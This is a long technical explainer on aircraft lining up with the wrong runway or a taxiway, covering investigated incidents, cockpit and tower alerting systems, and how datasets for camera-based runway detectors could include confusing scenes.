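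The captain later said that "maintaining the centerline required my full attention", as quoted in AirlineGeeks' *NTSB: Pilot Error Led to Attempted Taxiway Takeoff*. The centerline was yellow, the pavement was narrower than the runway, and there were no runway holding markings where he turned. The NTSB blamed his failure to recognise that the aircraft was not on the assigned runway, along with a plan continuation error. He had not followed the airline's procedure, which required both pilots to check all the available references and confirm the runway aloud.

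On the night of February 5, 2026, an SAS Airbus A320neo tried to take off from a taxiway at Brussels. Flightradar24's *Attempted taxiway takeoff* reports that the crew had clearance for runway 07R, but the captain turned onto a parallel taxiway before reaching it. The crew noticed the error at the routine 100-knot callout, and the aircraft reached 126 knots before they braked, according to AeroInside's *SAS A20N at Brussels on Feb 5th 2026, attempted takeoff from taxiway*. Nobody was hurt. Belgium's Air Accident Investigation Unit has classed it as a serious incident.

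### The view from the cockpit on the ground

In all four cases, the crew turned one runway or taxiway too early. The captains at Lexington and Taipei took the first runway they came to, and those at Orlando and Brussels took the taxiway just before the runway. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern may arise because a crew must cross the correct runway before they can turn too late. Crossing it gives them another chance to recognise it, with a close view that crews who turn early don't get.

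On an approach, pilots can often see several surfaces side by side and compare them. On the ground, they see the nearest pavement in detail and the rest at a very shallow angle. If a pilot's eyes are at height $h$ above one end of a runway of length $L$, the far end appears below the horizon by an angle of about

$$\beta\approx\frac{h}{L}$$

in radians. From 3 metres up, that is 0.16 degrees for Lexington's runway 26 and 0.08 for runway 22, which is twice as long. The difference is about five times the smallest detail that normal eyesight can resolve, so a pilot might notice it by day. At night, on a runway without lights, there would be nothing at the far end to see.

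Taxiways and runways are also connected, and painted lines lead from one to another, so a pilot can follow a line correctly and still arrive at the wrong place. At Taipei, the captain was following a real centreline when he turned onto the closed runway. On an approach, by contrast, a pilot who drifts towards a taxiway leaves the correct course, and a localizer can show the deviation.

Crews on the ground do have better evidence of which runway they are on. An approaching crew can't read the painted runway number until the last few hundred feet, while a taxiing crew can stop beside a sign that names the runway. Signs, heading and position on a chart all help to identify the particular surface. The pavement's appearance mostly shows what kind of surface it is. Knowing the kind couldn't have told the crew at Lexington which runway they were on, because both surfaces were runways.

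### A network that follows the line

Engineers have trained neural networks to help keep a taxiing aircraft on the taxiway centreline. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses one such system as a case study. The network uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its angle to the line, and a controller steers using those two numbers.

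Suppose that training minimises the squared error in both numbers. In simplified form, the quantity to reduce is

$$E=(\hat c-c)^2+(\hat\theta-\theta)^2$$

where $c$ and $\theta$ are the true distance and angle, and $\hat c$ and $\hat\theta$ are the network's estimates. An aircraft exactly on a centreline and parallel to it has $c=0$ and $\theta=0$, whichever centreline it is. If the network outputs two zeros all the way along Orlando's taxiway H, its error is zero, even if the aircraft should be on runway 17R.

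More training on the same task would not help, because neither output, $c$ or $\theta$, identifies the surface. The case study defines failure as straying too far from the centreline, so a safety guarantee based on that definition would still hold if the aircraft followed the wrong line perfectly. At a junction like Lexington's, where one line becomes three, the correct values of $c$ and $\theta$ depend on which branch the aircraft is supposed to take, and that information has to come from the taxi route.

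The Southwest captain who remarked on the centreline had to identify the runway as well as steer, and by his account steering took the attention he needed to identify it. The network's task never included identifying the runway, so the same result from the network would have a different cause.

### Runway or taxiway?

One missing piece is a network that recognises the kind of surface, such as AssistNet, which Ganeriwala and colleagues built to tell runways from taxiways and so help label pictures for training other systems. They had checked ALINA, their program for finding taxiway lines by colour, on 60,249 video frames, but it didn't work on runways. They wanted AssistNet to sort the pictures first, sending those of taxiways to ALINA and those of runways to a program they had yet to write.

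The pictures came from AssistTaxi, a collection of camera images from several airports, and the team labelled a subset by hand. AssistNet passes each picture through layers of filters and produces a number between 0 and 1, which a cut-off turns into one of the two labels. The team used 70 percent of the pictures for training, 20 percent for validation and 10 percent for a final test, but they don't report the accuracy on the final test or the size of the enlarged collection. If neighbouring frames from one video were used for both training and evaluation, the network could have reached its 99.5 percent partly by recognising scenes it had already seen.

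A classifier like this might have caught the mistake at Orlando, where the yellow line was visible in daylight. At Brussels, it would have had to work at night. At Lexington, it would have correctly labelled the surface a runway, and the crew would have had no warning. "Runway" would also have been a correct label for 05R at Taipei, despite the green lights. Recognising taxiways therefore addresses only some of these mistakes, and not those in the two fatal accidents, at Lexington and Taipei.

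### Matching the camera to a map

To tell one runway from another, a system needs to know where it is. *Exploiting Structure-from-Motion for Robust Vision-Based Map Matching for Aircraft Surface Movement* (2026) describes a way to work this out from a taxiing aircraft's camera and a satellite image:

1. The system follows the same points through a series of pictures and calculates both the camera's movement and the three-dimensional layout of the scene. This is called structure from motion.
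2. It finds the flat ground in that layout.
3. It redraws the ground as if from directly above and joins the pieces into a mosaic.
4. It looks for the place where the mosaic fits the satellite image.

Steps 2 and 3 deal with the low viewpoint. The mosaic restores the proper shape of markings that look like thin slivers from the cockpit, although it can't recover detail the camera never recorded. Using several pictures also lets the system combine markings that never appeared together in one frame.

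The researchers have tried this only at a football stadium at Tufts University, which they chose because the field is flat, visible from space and regularly marked. A stadium is a reasonable first test of the geometry, but it is easy to find on a map. An airport may have many stretches of taxiway with the same single yellow line, so the mosaic might fit several of them. The system could narrow the choice by recording the aircraft's turns, or by including a junction or a painted sign in the mosaic.

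An outdated satellite image would also cause errors. At Lexington, the airport had repainted the runway and closed part of a taxiway a week before the accident. Rain and darkness, as at Taipei, would make the image even harder to match.

Ganeriwala and colleagues cite a 2024 system by Delezenne and colleagues that combines a camera with an airport map to identify centrelines and help a drone choose its way at taxiway crossings. The map supplies the route information that a centreline follower lacks, but the system would still need the right destination and a way to notice if it had taken the wrong branch.

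A network could also read signs and compare the names on them with the clearance. But the Southwest captain read the correct sign while it was still ahead of him, and turned onto the taxiway before he reached the runway. To avoid the same mistake, a network would need to work out where each sign stands and which surface it refers to.

### Which checks would have caught each mistake?

For the table, we assume that a person or system makes each check after the aircraft has lined up and before the engines reach takeoff thrust. The answers are judgements based on the reported facts.

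| Check | Lexington | Taipei | Orlando | Brussels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the heading match the assigned runway? | Caught, 39° off | Missed, parallel | Missed, parallel | Missed, parallel |
| Is this surface a runway? | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Is the aircraft on the assigned runway's localizer? | Caught, if available | Caught | Caught, if available | Caught, if available |
| Is its position on the assigned runway? | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |

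Checking the aircraft's position is the only method that works in every case without a radio beam. It needs a map that shows the runways in the right places and a position accurate enough to tell neighbouring surfaces apart. At Taipei, the map would not have needed to show the closure, because the crew was assigned runway 05L and the aircraft was on 05R. After the Lexington accident, the NTSB endorsed wrong-runway alerts and cockpit displays that show the aircraft's position on an airport map.

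Tower controllers are another check, but an unreliable one. The Orlando controller saw the mistake in daylight and ordered the crew to stop. The Lexington controller was alone on duty and had turned to paperwork after clearing the flight. Taipei had no surface radar, and the council couldn't say whether radar would have shown the 747 turning onto the wrong runway, because heavy rain weakens the signal.

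When pilots check their runway matters as much as which check they use. The Comair pilots had set the correct heading before leaving the gate but did not compare it with the aircraft's heading after lining up. With the same braking, stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the SAS jet at 126 knots needed roughly three times as much pavement to stop as the Southwest jet at its peak airspeed of about 71 knots.

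## Which alerting systems catch a wrong-surface approach?

Several of the crews who chose the wrong surface had a localizer, a heading or a map available but didn't check it at the right moment. An alerting system checks automatically and interrupts the pilots or the controller if it finds a mismatch. Some alerts warn that the aircraft is lined up with something that isn't a runway, which a computer can detect using only the aircraft's position and a list of runways. To warn that the aircraft is lined up with the wrong runway, the computer also needs data on which runway the aircraft was cleared to land on.

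### From a position to a spoken warning

The best-documented cockpit alerts are options for Honeywell's enhanced ground proximity warning system, a computer that warns pilots of terrain. In outline, a taxiway warning takes four steps:

1. The computer reads the aircraft's position, direction of travel and height above the ground.
2. It looks up the nearby runways in a stored database.
3. It projects the aircraft's track forward to predict where the aircraft will land.
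4. If that place is not on a runway and the aircraft is low enough, it plays a spoken caution.

Step 3 limits how early the warning can come. Suppose an aircraft is a distance $x$ from the runway's near end and a distance $y$ to one side of its extended centreline, and its track differs from the runway's heading by an angle $\chi$. It will reach the runway's near end at a sideways distance of

$$y_p=y+x\tan\chi$$

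from the centreline. In a simplified system, the aircraft is not lined up with a runway of width $W$ if $|y_p|$ is greater than $W/2$ plus a safety margin.

The taxiway where the Delta crew landed at Atlanta was 200 feet from a runway 150 feet wide. From 3.6 nautical miles away, a one-degree change in track moves the predicted position about 380 feet, so a crew still making small corrections could appear to be heading for either surface. From 2,600 feet away, the same change moves it only 45 feet. This is probably one reason Honeywell's taxiway caution sounds only when the aircraft is low. By default, it sounds between 250 and 150 feet above the ground, or about 20 to 12 seconds before touchdown on a 3-degree approach at 140 knots.

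### What the alert would have changed at San Francisco

The NTSB asked Honeywell to simulate the Air Canada approach with its SmartLanding option, using data from the aircraft's flight recorder. The computer announced "Caution Taxiway, Caution Taxiway" at 235 feet, when the aircraft was 2,600 feet short of the seawall. The crew actually advanced the throttles 850 feet beyond the seawall. At an assumed 140 knots, or 236 feet per second, the alert would have come earlier by

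$$\frac{2{,}600+850}{236}\approx14.6\text{ seconds}$$

The crew would have needed some of that time to react, and the NTSB considers six seconds reasonable for pilots to recognise a cue, decide and act. With that delay, the go-around would have started at about 175 feet, eight or nine seconds earlier than it did. If the aircraft had then sunk as far as it actually did after the throttles moved, its lowest point would have been roughly 145 feet instead of 60. It would have begun climbing more than 900 feet before it reached the first airliner on the taxiway.

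This estimate assumes that the crew would have obeyed the alert. The caution would have sounded just before the controller confirmed that runway 28R was clear, so the pilots would have heard a warning and then a reassurance within a couple of seconds. The simulation tested when the equipment would alert, not how two tired pilots would respond. However, the NTSB cites research by Khatwa (2004) in which a related Honeywell product helped pilots recognise position conflicts.

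Air Canada had installed the basic warning computer on this A320 but not the runway features. The related product required GPS, which the aircraft did not have. By June 2018, Air Canada had fitted GPS to its whole A320-200 fleet.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, voted for the report but thought a requirement for such alerts was redundant. He argued that commercial aircraft already have instruments that show alignment with the runway, and that a crew should go around if the instruments disagree with the approach at 500 feet. That check would come about 40 seconds before touchdown, twice as early as the taxiway caution, but it works only if somebody looks at the instruments. At Seattle, the crews in 2005 and 2015 had a localizer on display and still continued towards the taxiway. An audible alert is a useful second defence because it doesn't depend on a pilot choosing to check.

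### Is it the cleared runway?

A taxiway caution would not have helped the Envoy crew who landed on runway 10L at O'Hare instead of 10C, because 10L is a runway. The NTSB made separate recommendations for alerts that an aircraft is not lined up with a runway and alerts that it is lined up with the wrong one. It considered the first kind feasible with existing equipment, partly because a computer can identify a taxiway landing without a map of the taxiways. But in 2018 the board knew of no automated system that could reliably determine whether an aircraft was lined up with the runway it was cleared to use.

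*Aircraft-Based Technologies* (2022), a plan from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), also distinguishes alerts for "not a runway" from alerts for a runway other than the one programmed in the flight computer. Its examples of available products include Honeywell's SmartRunway and SmartLanding and a Collins Aerospace system, which can warn of a surface that isn't a runway. None of the alerting products it cites warns of landing on a runway other than the programmed one.

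Honeywell's older Runway Awareness and Advisory System (RAAS) announces the runway ahead, for example "Approaching 34L". The pilots must compare the name with their clearance. On the Envoy approach, "Approaching 10L" would have been a valuable clue. A crew lined up with a taxiway might hear no announcement, and a missing announcement is hard to notice.

The Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Runway Safety Alerting Subgroup Recommendation Report* (2024) lists "Runway Disagree" among the callouts already available. It alerts the crew when the aircraft has lined up for takeoff on something other than the programmed runway. This could have caught the mistake at Lexington if the crew had programmed runway 22.

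Some alerts could catch a wrong runway indirectly. A warning that the runway is too short might have helped at Branson, but not at Rapid City, where the runway at the wrong airport was longer than the intended one.

SURF-A, Honeywell's newest system, warns of traffic on the runway. According to *Honeywell Aerospace runway safety technology selected by Aeromexico for intended deployment* (Kress, 2026), it combines GPS with the positions that other aircraft broadcast over ADS-B, and warns about 30 and 15 seconds before a predicted collision. It could therefore have helped at Delhi, where the Ariana crew landed on a runway from which controllers had told another airliner to take off. It probably would not have helped at San Francisco, where the other aircraft were on a taxiway. AIN (2025) describes SmartRunway and SmartLanding as the products that deal with wrong-surface alignment.

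### Why San Francisco's tower had no alarm

The surface surveillance display used by controllers at San Francisco combined radar, ADS-B and multilateration (locating a transponder by comparing when its signal reaches several receivers). The system sounded an alarm if it predicted a collision on a runway between two aircraft, or between an aircraft and a vehicle. It had no rule for an aircraft on approach to a taxiway, so it gave no alarm, as designed.

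The controller's display wasn't much help either. It showed Air Canada's symbol just to the right of the runway centreline, which he considered normal for that approach. The symbol then disappeared for 12 seconds because the aircraft had left the system's coverage area, and it reappeared one second before the crew advanced the throttles. The controller could still see the aircraft through the window, but the angle from the tower made it hard to tell the runway from the taxiway.

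In March 2011, after the taxiway landing at Atlanta, the NTSB asked the FAA to review whether ASDE-X, a similar surface surveillance system, could detect taxiway landings, and to add alerts wherever feasible. The FAA refused two months later, arguing that predicting taxiway landings would weaken the alerts for a more likely danger, an aircraft arriving at a closed or occupied runway.

The objection had some logic, because if the software wrongly predicts that an aircraft will land on the taxiway, controllers get a false alarm and may get no warning that the runway is occupied. The FAA thought the problem would be worst at some airports with close parallel runways or offset thresholds. The NTSB accepted that there were trade-offs but objected that the FAA had judged them without carrying out the review.

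In February 2018, seven months after the Air Canada incident, the FAA tested the idea at Seattle. Engineers set the system to treat a taxiway as a closed runway, and a test aircraft flew several approaches in each of four scenarios. The system gave an alarm when the aircraft was within 20 seconds or 3,000 feet of landing. It gave no false alarms, even for another taxiway only 407 feet from a runway.

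The NTSB concluded that the tests appeared to have resolved the FAA's concerns. The tests were good evidence that the system could detect taxiway approaches at Seattle, but weaker evidence that false alarms would be rare. If the aircraft made 20 approaches, a system with a 10 percent false-alarm rate would still have about a one-in-eight chance of producing no false alarms. Even one false alarm in 10,000 landings would mean between 15 and 20 a year at an airport as busy as Seattle's, where crews made fewer than one documented taxiway mistake a year. The results the NTSB reports also don't address whether alerts for an occupied runway became slower.

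### What the FAA has installed since

Seattle began using the ASDE-X Taxiway Arrival Prediction (ATAP) software in May 2018. By March 2023 the FAA had installed it at 43 airports, according to Axios' *Airports get new tech to prevent off-runway landings* (2023). Only 44 US airports had the surveillance systems it needs in 2024, so the alerts proved feasible at nearly all of them.

AIN (2023) credits ATAP with preventing more than 50 attempted taxiway landings since 2018, or about ten a year. The figure is encouraging, but without the total number of alerts, it doesn't show how often controllers received false ones. Some of the crews might also have corrected themselves without an alert, as a Southwest crew did at Seattle in January 2005 when they saw a painted X and went around from 250 feet. Had ATAP been in use, it would probably have sounded at about that height, and the go-around could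 have been counted as a landing the software prevented.

Tower alerts also take longer to reach the pilots. Based on a rough calculation from the recorded heights, an ATAP alarm at San Francisco would have sounded 4 to 11 seconds before the crew began their go-around, compared with more than 14 seconds for the cockpit caution. The controller would then have had to understand the alarm and speak to the crew. Another conversation on the same frequency could have delayed the warning further.

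ATAP covers landings on taxiways, but not on the wrong open runway. For that, the FAA introduced Approach Runway Verification (ARV), a function of the software that controllers use to track flights. The pilots' union ALPA (2024) says ARV monitors each aircraft's track and alerts controllers if the aircraft strays from a defined approach course. The FAA (2024) announced the launch in March 2024, with Austin among the first sites. The FAA (2025) reported that ARV was in 85 control towers a year later, but gave no count of alerts, wrong-surface landings prevented or false alarms.

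SKYbrary's *Approach Runway Verification (ARV)* (2025) lists adjacent runways, taxiways and wrong airports among the errors ARV can detect, but coverage depends on each airport's setup. An FAA information sheet for one airport lists only closed runways, taxiways and wrong airports. A tower with ARV may therefore lack the adjacent-runway alert that would have mattered at O'Hare.

| System | Who receives the alert | Lined up with a taxiway | Lined up with the wrong open runway |
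|---|---|---|---|
| RAAS | Pilots | No taxiway caution on approach | Names the runway, but pilots must compare it with the clearance |
| SmartLanding | Pilots | Warns at low height | Names the runway, but pilots must compare it with the clearance |
| SURF-A | Pilots | Probably no alert | Warns only if traffic creates a collision risk |
| ATAP | Controllers | Warns shortly before landing | No alert |
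| ARV | Controllers | Warns if set up for it | Warns if set up for it |

A correct alert helps only if a controller acts on it. At O'Hare, the tower controller noticed Envoy's mistake without an alert but didn't tell the crew.

Coverage is also uneven. Most wrong-surface landings happen at airports with small and medium-sized towers, while ATAP depends on surveillance equipment found mostly at major airports. ARV can serve smaller airports, but its 85 towers are only about a sixth of the national total.

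Surveillance also works best when every aircraft and vehicle at the airport carries a transponder. In the March 2026 collision at LaGuardia, for example, a regional jet hit a fire truck that had no transponder, and the airport's ASDE-X system gave no alarm, according to WTOP.

### From recommendation to requirement

The NTSB has been asking for mandatory cockpit alerts since the Lexington crash.

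| Recommendation | What the NTSB asked for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A-07-45 (2007) | Moving airport maps, or alerts for takeoff from a taxiway or the wrong runway | FAA declined to require them; NTSB closed it as "Unacceptable Action" in July 2014 |
| A-11-12 and A-11-13 (2011) | A review of ASDE-X and, where feasible, taxiway-landing alerts | NTSB closed both as "Unacceptable Action" in September 2011 |
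| A-18-25 (2018) | Required cockpit alerts for "not a runway" | Open in August 2024 |
| A-18-26 (2018) | Development, then required use, of cockpit alerts for the wrong runway | Open in August 2024 |
| A-18-27 (2018) | Taxiway-landing alerts in towers | Closed by August 2024 |

The two 2018 recommendations for cockpit alerts cover aircraft, including light aircraft, landing at the main airports in the busier classes of controlled airspace. Landsberg thought this was too broad and wanted to concentrate on heavier aircraft. Most wrong-surface landings involve general aviation, but the FAA had judged a collision in those cases "extremely improbable".

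The FAA's position changed after a series of close calls on runways. In a September 2023 letter, the FAA (2023) told the Investigative Technologies committee to advise on how to require cockpit alerts. In August 2024, the committee recommended that the FAA require runway alerting on newly built large airliners, but left the starting date blank. It couldn't agree on a requirement for existing aircraft, although the NTSB and some members wanted one. It focused on airlines and suggested that another group consider general aviation.

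One weakness of the proposal is that the required features wouldn't necessarily have to meet the FAA's formal definition of an alert. A system that only names the runway ahead might satisfy the requirement, leaving the crew to notice that it is the wrong one.

Cost is part of the disagreement over older aircraft. CAST estimated that advisory and alerting equipment would cost $50,000 per aircraft, or $35 million for a fleet of 700. The committee also noted that some old aircraft have outdated electronics and too few years left in service to justify the expense. Other aircraft already have the features installed, and the airline only has to activate them.

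Kress reports that Southwest equipped its fleet of more than 700 aircraft with SmartRunway and SmartLanding in 2025, and that more than 6,000 airliners, about a quarter of the world's fleet, have these products or RAAS. The share with a taxiway caution must be smaller if some have only RAAS.

SURF-A was still awaiting certification in mid-2026. Honeywell had earlier aimed for early 2026, according to Aviation Week's *Honeywell Surf-A Retrofits Could Reduce Runway Collision Risk*, but by the time of Kress's announcement it expected the first approvals in the last quarter of 2026 and others in 2027. Aviation Week also reports that the system will run only on a newer version of the warning computer because the older one lacks the capacity. So some airlines will need new hardware as well as software.

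### When an alert is wrong or missing

Alerts depend on an accurate runway database. If an airport opens a runway after the last update, a not-a-runway system could warn every crew that lands there correctly. A closed runway is still in the database, so an aircraft approaching it would get no warning unless somebody had entered the closure.

Late runway changes are the main difficulty for an alert that compares the aircraft's path with a programmed runway. Suppose that in one approach in 200 the crew accepts a neighbouring runway by radio and doesn't reprogram the computer. Suppose also that one approach in 100,000 lines up with the wrong runway, which is roughly the US rate. The system would then give 500 false warnings for every real one, and pilots would soon have good reason to ignore it.

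A not-a-runway alert avoids this problem, because a late change from one runway to another still leaves the aircraft lined up with a runway. It can still be a nuisance if it sounds during a normal turn close to the airport. The committee considered timing, volume, wording and false alerts critical, and wanted airlines to be able to adjust the settings for their own operations. This could reduce nuisance alerts, but an airline that restricted an alert too much could also suppress useful ones.

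### Which checks are independent?

Each kind of alert matches one of the two errors a learned runway detector can make. A not-a-runway alert could catch a false detection, such as a taxiway detected as a runway, before the aircraft lands there. It would not catch wrong-target selection, because the system would have chosen a real runway, but the wrong one.

Either alert is most useful if it doesn't depend on the camera. If glare hides the paint, a second network that uses the same picture may make the same mistake, but glare doesn't affect a satellite position. The NTSB followed the same principle when it wanted pilots to have position information "independent of, and dissimilar from" the ILS.

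The benefit can be large. Suppose a camera system guides an aircraft towards the wrong surface once in 10,000 approaches, and an alert fails to catch such an error once in 1,000 times. If the failures are independent, the combined failure rate is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}=\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

If a single fault defeats both the detector and the alert once in 100,000 approaches, the combined failure rate rises to about one in 100,000, roughly a hundred times the rate without that fault. Improving the detector or the alert separately would hardly lower it, because the shared fault would cause nearly all the remaining failures.

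If a false satellite position leads a camera system to mistake runway 28L for 28R, a cockpit alert that uses the same position would also calculate that the aircraft was lined up with 28R, and might even announce "Approaching 28R". A second satellite receiver would protect against a broken receiver, but not against a false signal that reaches both.

| Fault | Camera system that selects a runway by satellite | Cockpit alert using satellite position | Localizer | Tower radar |
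|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare hides the markings | Affected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| False satellite signal | Affected | Affected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Error in the aircraft's runway database | Affected | Affected if it uses the same data | Unaffected if tuned separately | Unaffected |
| Crew programs the wrong runway | Affected | Wrong-runway alert affected | Affected if tuned automatically | Unaffected |

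Tower surveillance sometimes depends on the aircraft's satellite receiver. With ADS-B, an aircraft broadcasts the position its own equipment calculates, so a false position can also appear on the controller's display. This is a risk at airports with the FAA's Surface Awareness Initiative, which uses ADS-B to show surface traffic where there is no other surveillance tool. ASDE-X also uses radar and multilateration, which measure the aircraft's position from the ground.

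For a camera system, engineers would need to trace each check back to its sensor, its database and the person who entered the runway into the system. A localizer tuned from a separate copy of the clearance would be a strong check on a camera system guided by satellite position. If the runway has no localizer, a controller with ground radar and the correct clearance could provide the same check, though the warning would take longer to reach the aircraft.

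## How should training and test sets include confusers?

An independent alert can catch a detector's mistakes, but engineers can't tell how much they are relying on the alert until they know how often the detector is wrong. To measure that, they need images of the kinds of scenes that have misled pilots, with every surface labelled. The images need to come from enough separate approaches to support a claim about a low error rate.

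### From cases to image settings

The table lists features from the investigated cases that an engineer can set in a simulator or look for when filming. The last column gives the detector's correct output, which is not always "no runway".

| Confuser | Cases | What to vary in the image | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel taxiway by day | Seattle | Width, from a third of the runway's to equal; gap of 200 to 600 ft; square or tapered end; pale or dark surface | Taxiway |
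| Glare and wet pavement | Seattle | Height and direction of the sun; wet or dry surface; cloud shadow | Same as in dull light |
| Taxiway lights at night | Atlanta, Pullman | Colour and brightness; runway and approach lights on or off | Taxiway |
| Queue of aircraft | San Francisco, Philadelphia | Number, spacing and wingspan; beacons and landing lights | Taxiway |
| Closed runway | San Francisco | Runway lights on or off; size and flash rate of the X; work lights | Closed runway, if the X is legible |
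| Neighbouring runway | O'Hare, Delhi | Distance between centrelines; which runway has approach lights; haze | Runway, for both |
| Nearby airport | Wichita, Branson, Rapid City | Distance and direction from the destination; runway size and brightness | Runway |
| Road | Mackay, Jaipur | Angle to the runway, from 0 to 33°; lamp colour and spacing; traffic; bends | Road |
| Lit building | Dublin | Height; red lights steady or flashing | Nothing |

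Neighbouring runways and those at nearby airports are real runways, so they belong in tests of the later stage that selects the cleared runway. Taxiways, roads and buildings can serve as hard negatives, which are training examples that contain no runway but in which the detector wrongly reports one, or nearly does. A closed runway is harder to classify because it may look the same as an open one from a distance. The system should get closures from notices, not from the image.

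*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) sorts the contents of an image by their value for identifying a runway. The primary features are the four-sided shape, the clear edge and the main markings. Secondary features, such as a control tower or tyre marks, can support a detection but may be absent. Features in a third group, such as vegetation and nearby buildings, should make no difference. Features in a fourth group count against a detection. For example, cars, a central divider and traffic signs suggest a highway.

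Parallel taxiways have been listed among the secondary features that support a runway detection. This makes sense because a taxiway indicates an airport, but crews have also landed on taxiways. Engineers should therefore check that the detector still boxes the runway when they erase the taxiway from an image, and that it doesn't box the taxiway when they erase the runway. They should also list the taxiway features that count as evidence against a runway, such as a yellow centreline and green or blue lights.

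### Building the set

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose airports with known confusers, and some ordinary ones, and divide them into training, development and test groups before making any images.
2. Render or film approaches to the runway, and others lined up with a taxiway or road.
3. Label open runways, closed runways, taxiways and roads as separate classes.
4. Train the detector, then run it on further images from the training airports.
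5. Collect the false detections, check them against a map and add them to the training set as hard negatives.
6. Retrain, and repeat steps 4 and 5 until false detections at the development airports stop falling.
7. Test the detector on the remaining airports.

Step 1 divides the images by airport because, as Dario and colleagues warn, images of the same runway are so alike that a random split leaks information from the training images into the validation images. A network trained on Seattle could learn to reject taxiway Tango by recognising the buildings beside it. Each type of confuser should appear at airports in all three groups. If every square-ended taxiway were in the training group, the test couldn't show whether the network had learned to reject such taxiways at other airports. Patterson and Frierson's list of 110 airports with taxiway events would be a good source of candidates.

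Adding airports to a dataset is usually more useful than adding images of each one. Cappi and colleagues note that thousands of images of one runway would be very similar and could lead to overfitting, while a few dozen might leave out unusual situations.

Step 3 need not involve much manual work, because engineers could outline taxiways and roads from a map with the same geometry that LARD's generator uses to label runway corners. They could then train the detector to name all four classes, which would directly train the network to tell them apart. Alternatively, they could keep "runway" as the only output and use the other labels to sort the detector's errors, which would require fewer changes to an existing system.

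The map check in step 5 is needed because, in a set like LARD 2.0, a box that matches no label may contain a real runway, and adding it as a hard negative would teach the detector to reject runways.

Hard negatives are useful because most of a picture is easy background. In a common form of training, a patch with no runway contributes an error of

$$-\ln(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of a runway that the network assigns to it. A patch of grass with $p=0.001$ contributes about 0.001, and a taxiway with $p=0.9$ contributes 2.3. But if there are 10,000 patches of grass for every such taxiway, the grass contributes 10 in total and outweighs the taxiway. With 100 patches per taxiway, the grass contributes only 0.1, so training concentrates on the taxiway.

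### Do hard negatives and synthetic images help?

In LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues report a comparison that amounts to an unintended test of hard negatives. Treating runways just outside the approach cone as background during training, not as targets, cut detections of those runways by about two-fifths. The effect is modest, but these runways look almost the same as those just inside the cone. Taxiways differ from runways in paint, lights and often width, so hard negatives should work better for them, at least at distances where the camera can resolve the differences.

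Easy negatives are less informative than confusers. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) describes an Airbus network that sorts small images into aircraft, vehicles, people and a "negative" class, whose examples come from places with no object. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3 percent) correctly. Such negatives train the network on empty pavement but may not include a shadow or sign that resembles a vehicle. The equivalent for a runway detector would be training on many images of grass and very few of taxiways.

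Airbus collected the video for this work on 400 flights over two years. Running a runway detector on footage like this would be an easy way to find hard negatives in real images, including some that nobody had thought to simulate.

The daytime tests by Chigot and colleagues provide better numbers for synthetic images. Adding 10,000 synthetic daytime images to the real ones raised AP by 6.7 points. When half of the synthetic images were night scenes instead, the daytime gain was 8.2 points. The difference between the two gains could be due to chance, but using half of the synthetic images for a different condition did no obvious harm by day. However, a detector trained only on synthetic images lost 1.5 points when half of them became night scenes, so it seems safer to keep some real images.

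These are AP scores, so they don't show whether simulated scenes would stop a detector from boxing taxiways.

A detector trained to reject taxiways may also start to miss runways. The LARD 2.0 comparison is somewhat reassuring, because both detectors had an AP of 96.7 at the loosest overlap threshold on the runways they were trained to detect, so learning to reject other runways did not visibly worsen detection. But a wide taxiway can look more like a small runway than like a typical taxiway, and some runways are narrower than San Francisco's taxiway C. The training set should therefore include narrow runways seen from the same distances as the wide taxiways.

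When a taxiway is so far away that it is only a few pixels wide and looks just like a runway, penalising the detector for labelling it a runway may teach it to memorise the surroundings or reject distant runways. Engineers could exclude such patches from the training loss until the aircraft is close enough for the two to look different. After each round of training on hard negatives, they should count missed runways as well as false detections.

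### A test from San Francisco

The scene at San Francisco in 2017 provides five settings that a simulator could change independently:

| Setting | Options | What a change in the result could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Runway 28L | Lit or dark | The detector responds to how many lit strips are in view |
| Taxiway C | Queue of airliners or empty | The airliners' lights make the taxiway look more like a runway |
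| Guard lights | On or off | Yellow lights across the taxiway affect the detection |
| Aircraft | Offset, in line with taxiway C, or centred on 28R | The detector favours whatever is straight ahead |
| Runway 28R | Lit or dark | The detector boxes the taxiway when it can't find the runway |

With two options each, they give $2^5=32$ combinations. Some are unlikely in practice, such as an approach to 28R with its lights off, but they help separate the effects of cues that occurred together on the night of the incident.

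An engineer can isolate the queue's effect by rendering the same approach twice, with and without the airliners. The aircraft's path, the weather, the work lights and the other four settings stay the same, so if the detector boxes the taxiway in only one version, the queue caused the difference. If the camera adjusts exposure automatically, adding bright lights may darken the rest of the picture, so the engineer should run the pair once with fixed exposure and once with automatic exposure.

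Suppose an engineer does this for 100 slightly different paths, with these invented results:

| | Boxed without the queue | Not boxed without the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed with the queue | 4 | 14 |
| Not boxed with the queue | 2 | 80 |

The detector boxes the taxiway on 18 of the 100 paths with the queue and 6 without it, a rise of 12 percentage points. Only the 16 pairs with different results are evidence about the queue's effect, and in 14 of them the detector boxes the taxiway only when the queue is present. If the queue had no effect, a split at least that uneven in either direction would happen about once in 240 tests. Two unrelated sets of 100 approaches would give a less precise estimate, because the paths would also differ between the sets.

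The 32 combinations can also show whether one cue's effect depends on another. If the queue adds 12 points when 28L is dark but only 2 when it is lit, the queue matters mainly when the runway is dark. The expectation theory predicts the same pattern for pilots, but in a single-frame detector it would probably come from the training images, for instance if most lit runways in them appeared in pairs.

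A detector may also have confusers that don't fool pilots, such as the control towers that a student team's network marked as runway. A test based only on pilots' mistakes would miss these, so the procedure includes ordinary airports and collects the detector's errors there. Engineers could also take the search that Moss and colleagues used to find missed runways and run it over the settings in the table of confusers.

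### Does the simulator show what misled the crew?

Simulated images may leave out the detail that caused the mistake. Images based on satellite photographs keep the sunlight and pavement conditions from the day the photograph was taken, so they can't show the same taxiway both wet and dry. Flight simulators can change the weather and time of day, but they may give every airport similar lights, which could leave out the unusually bright taxiway lights that helped mislead the crew at Atlanta.

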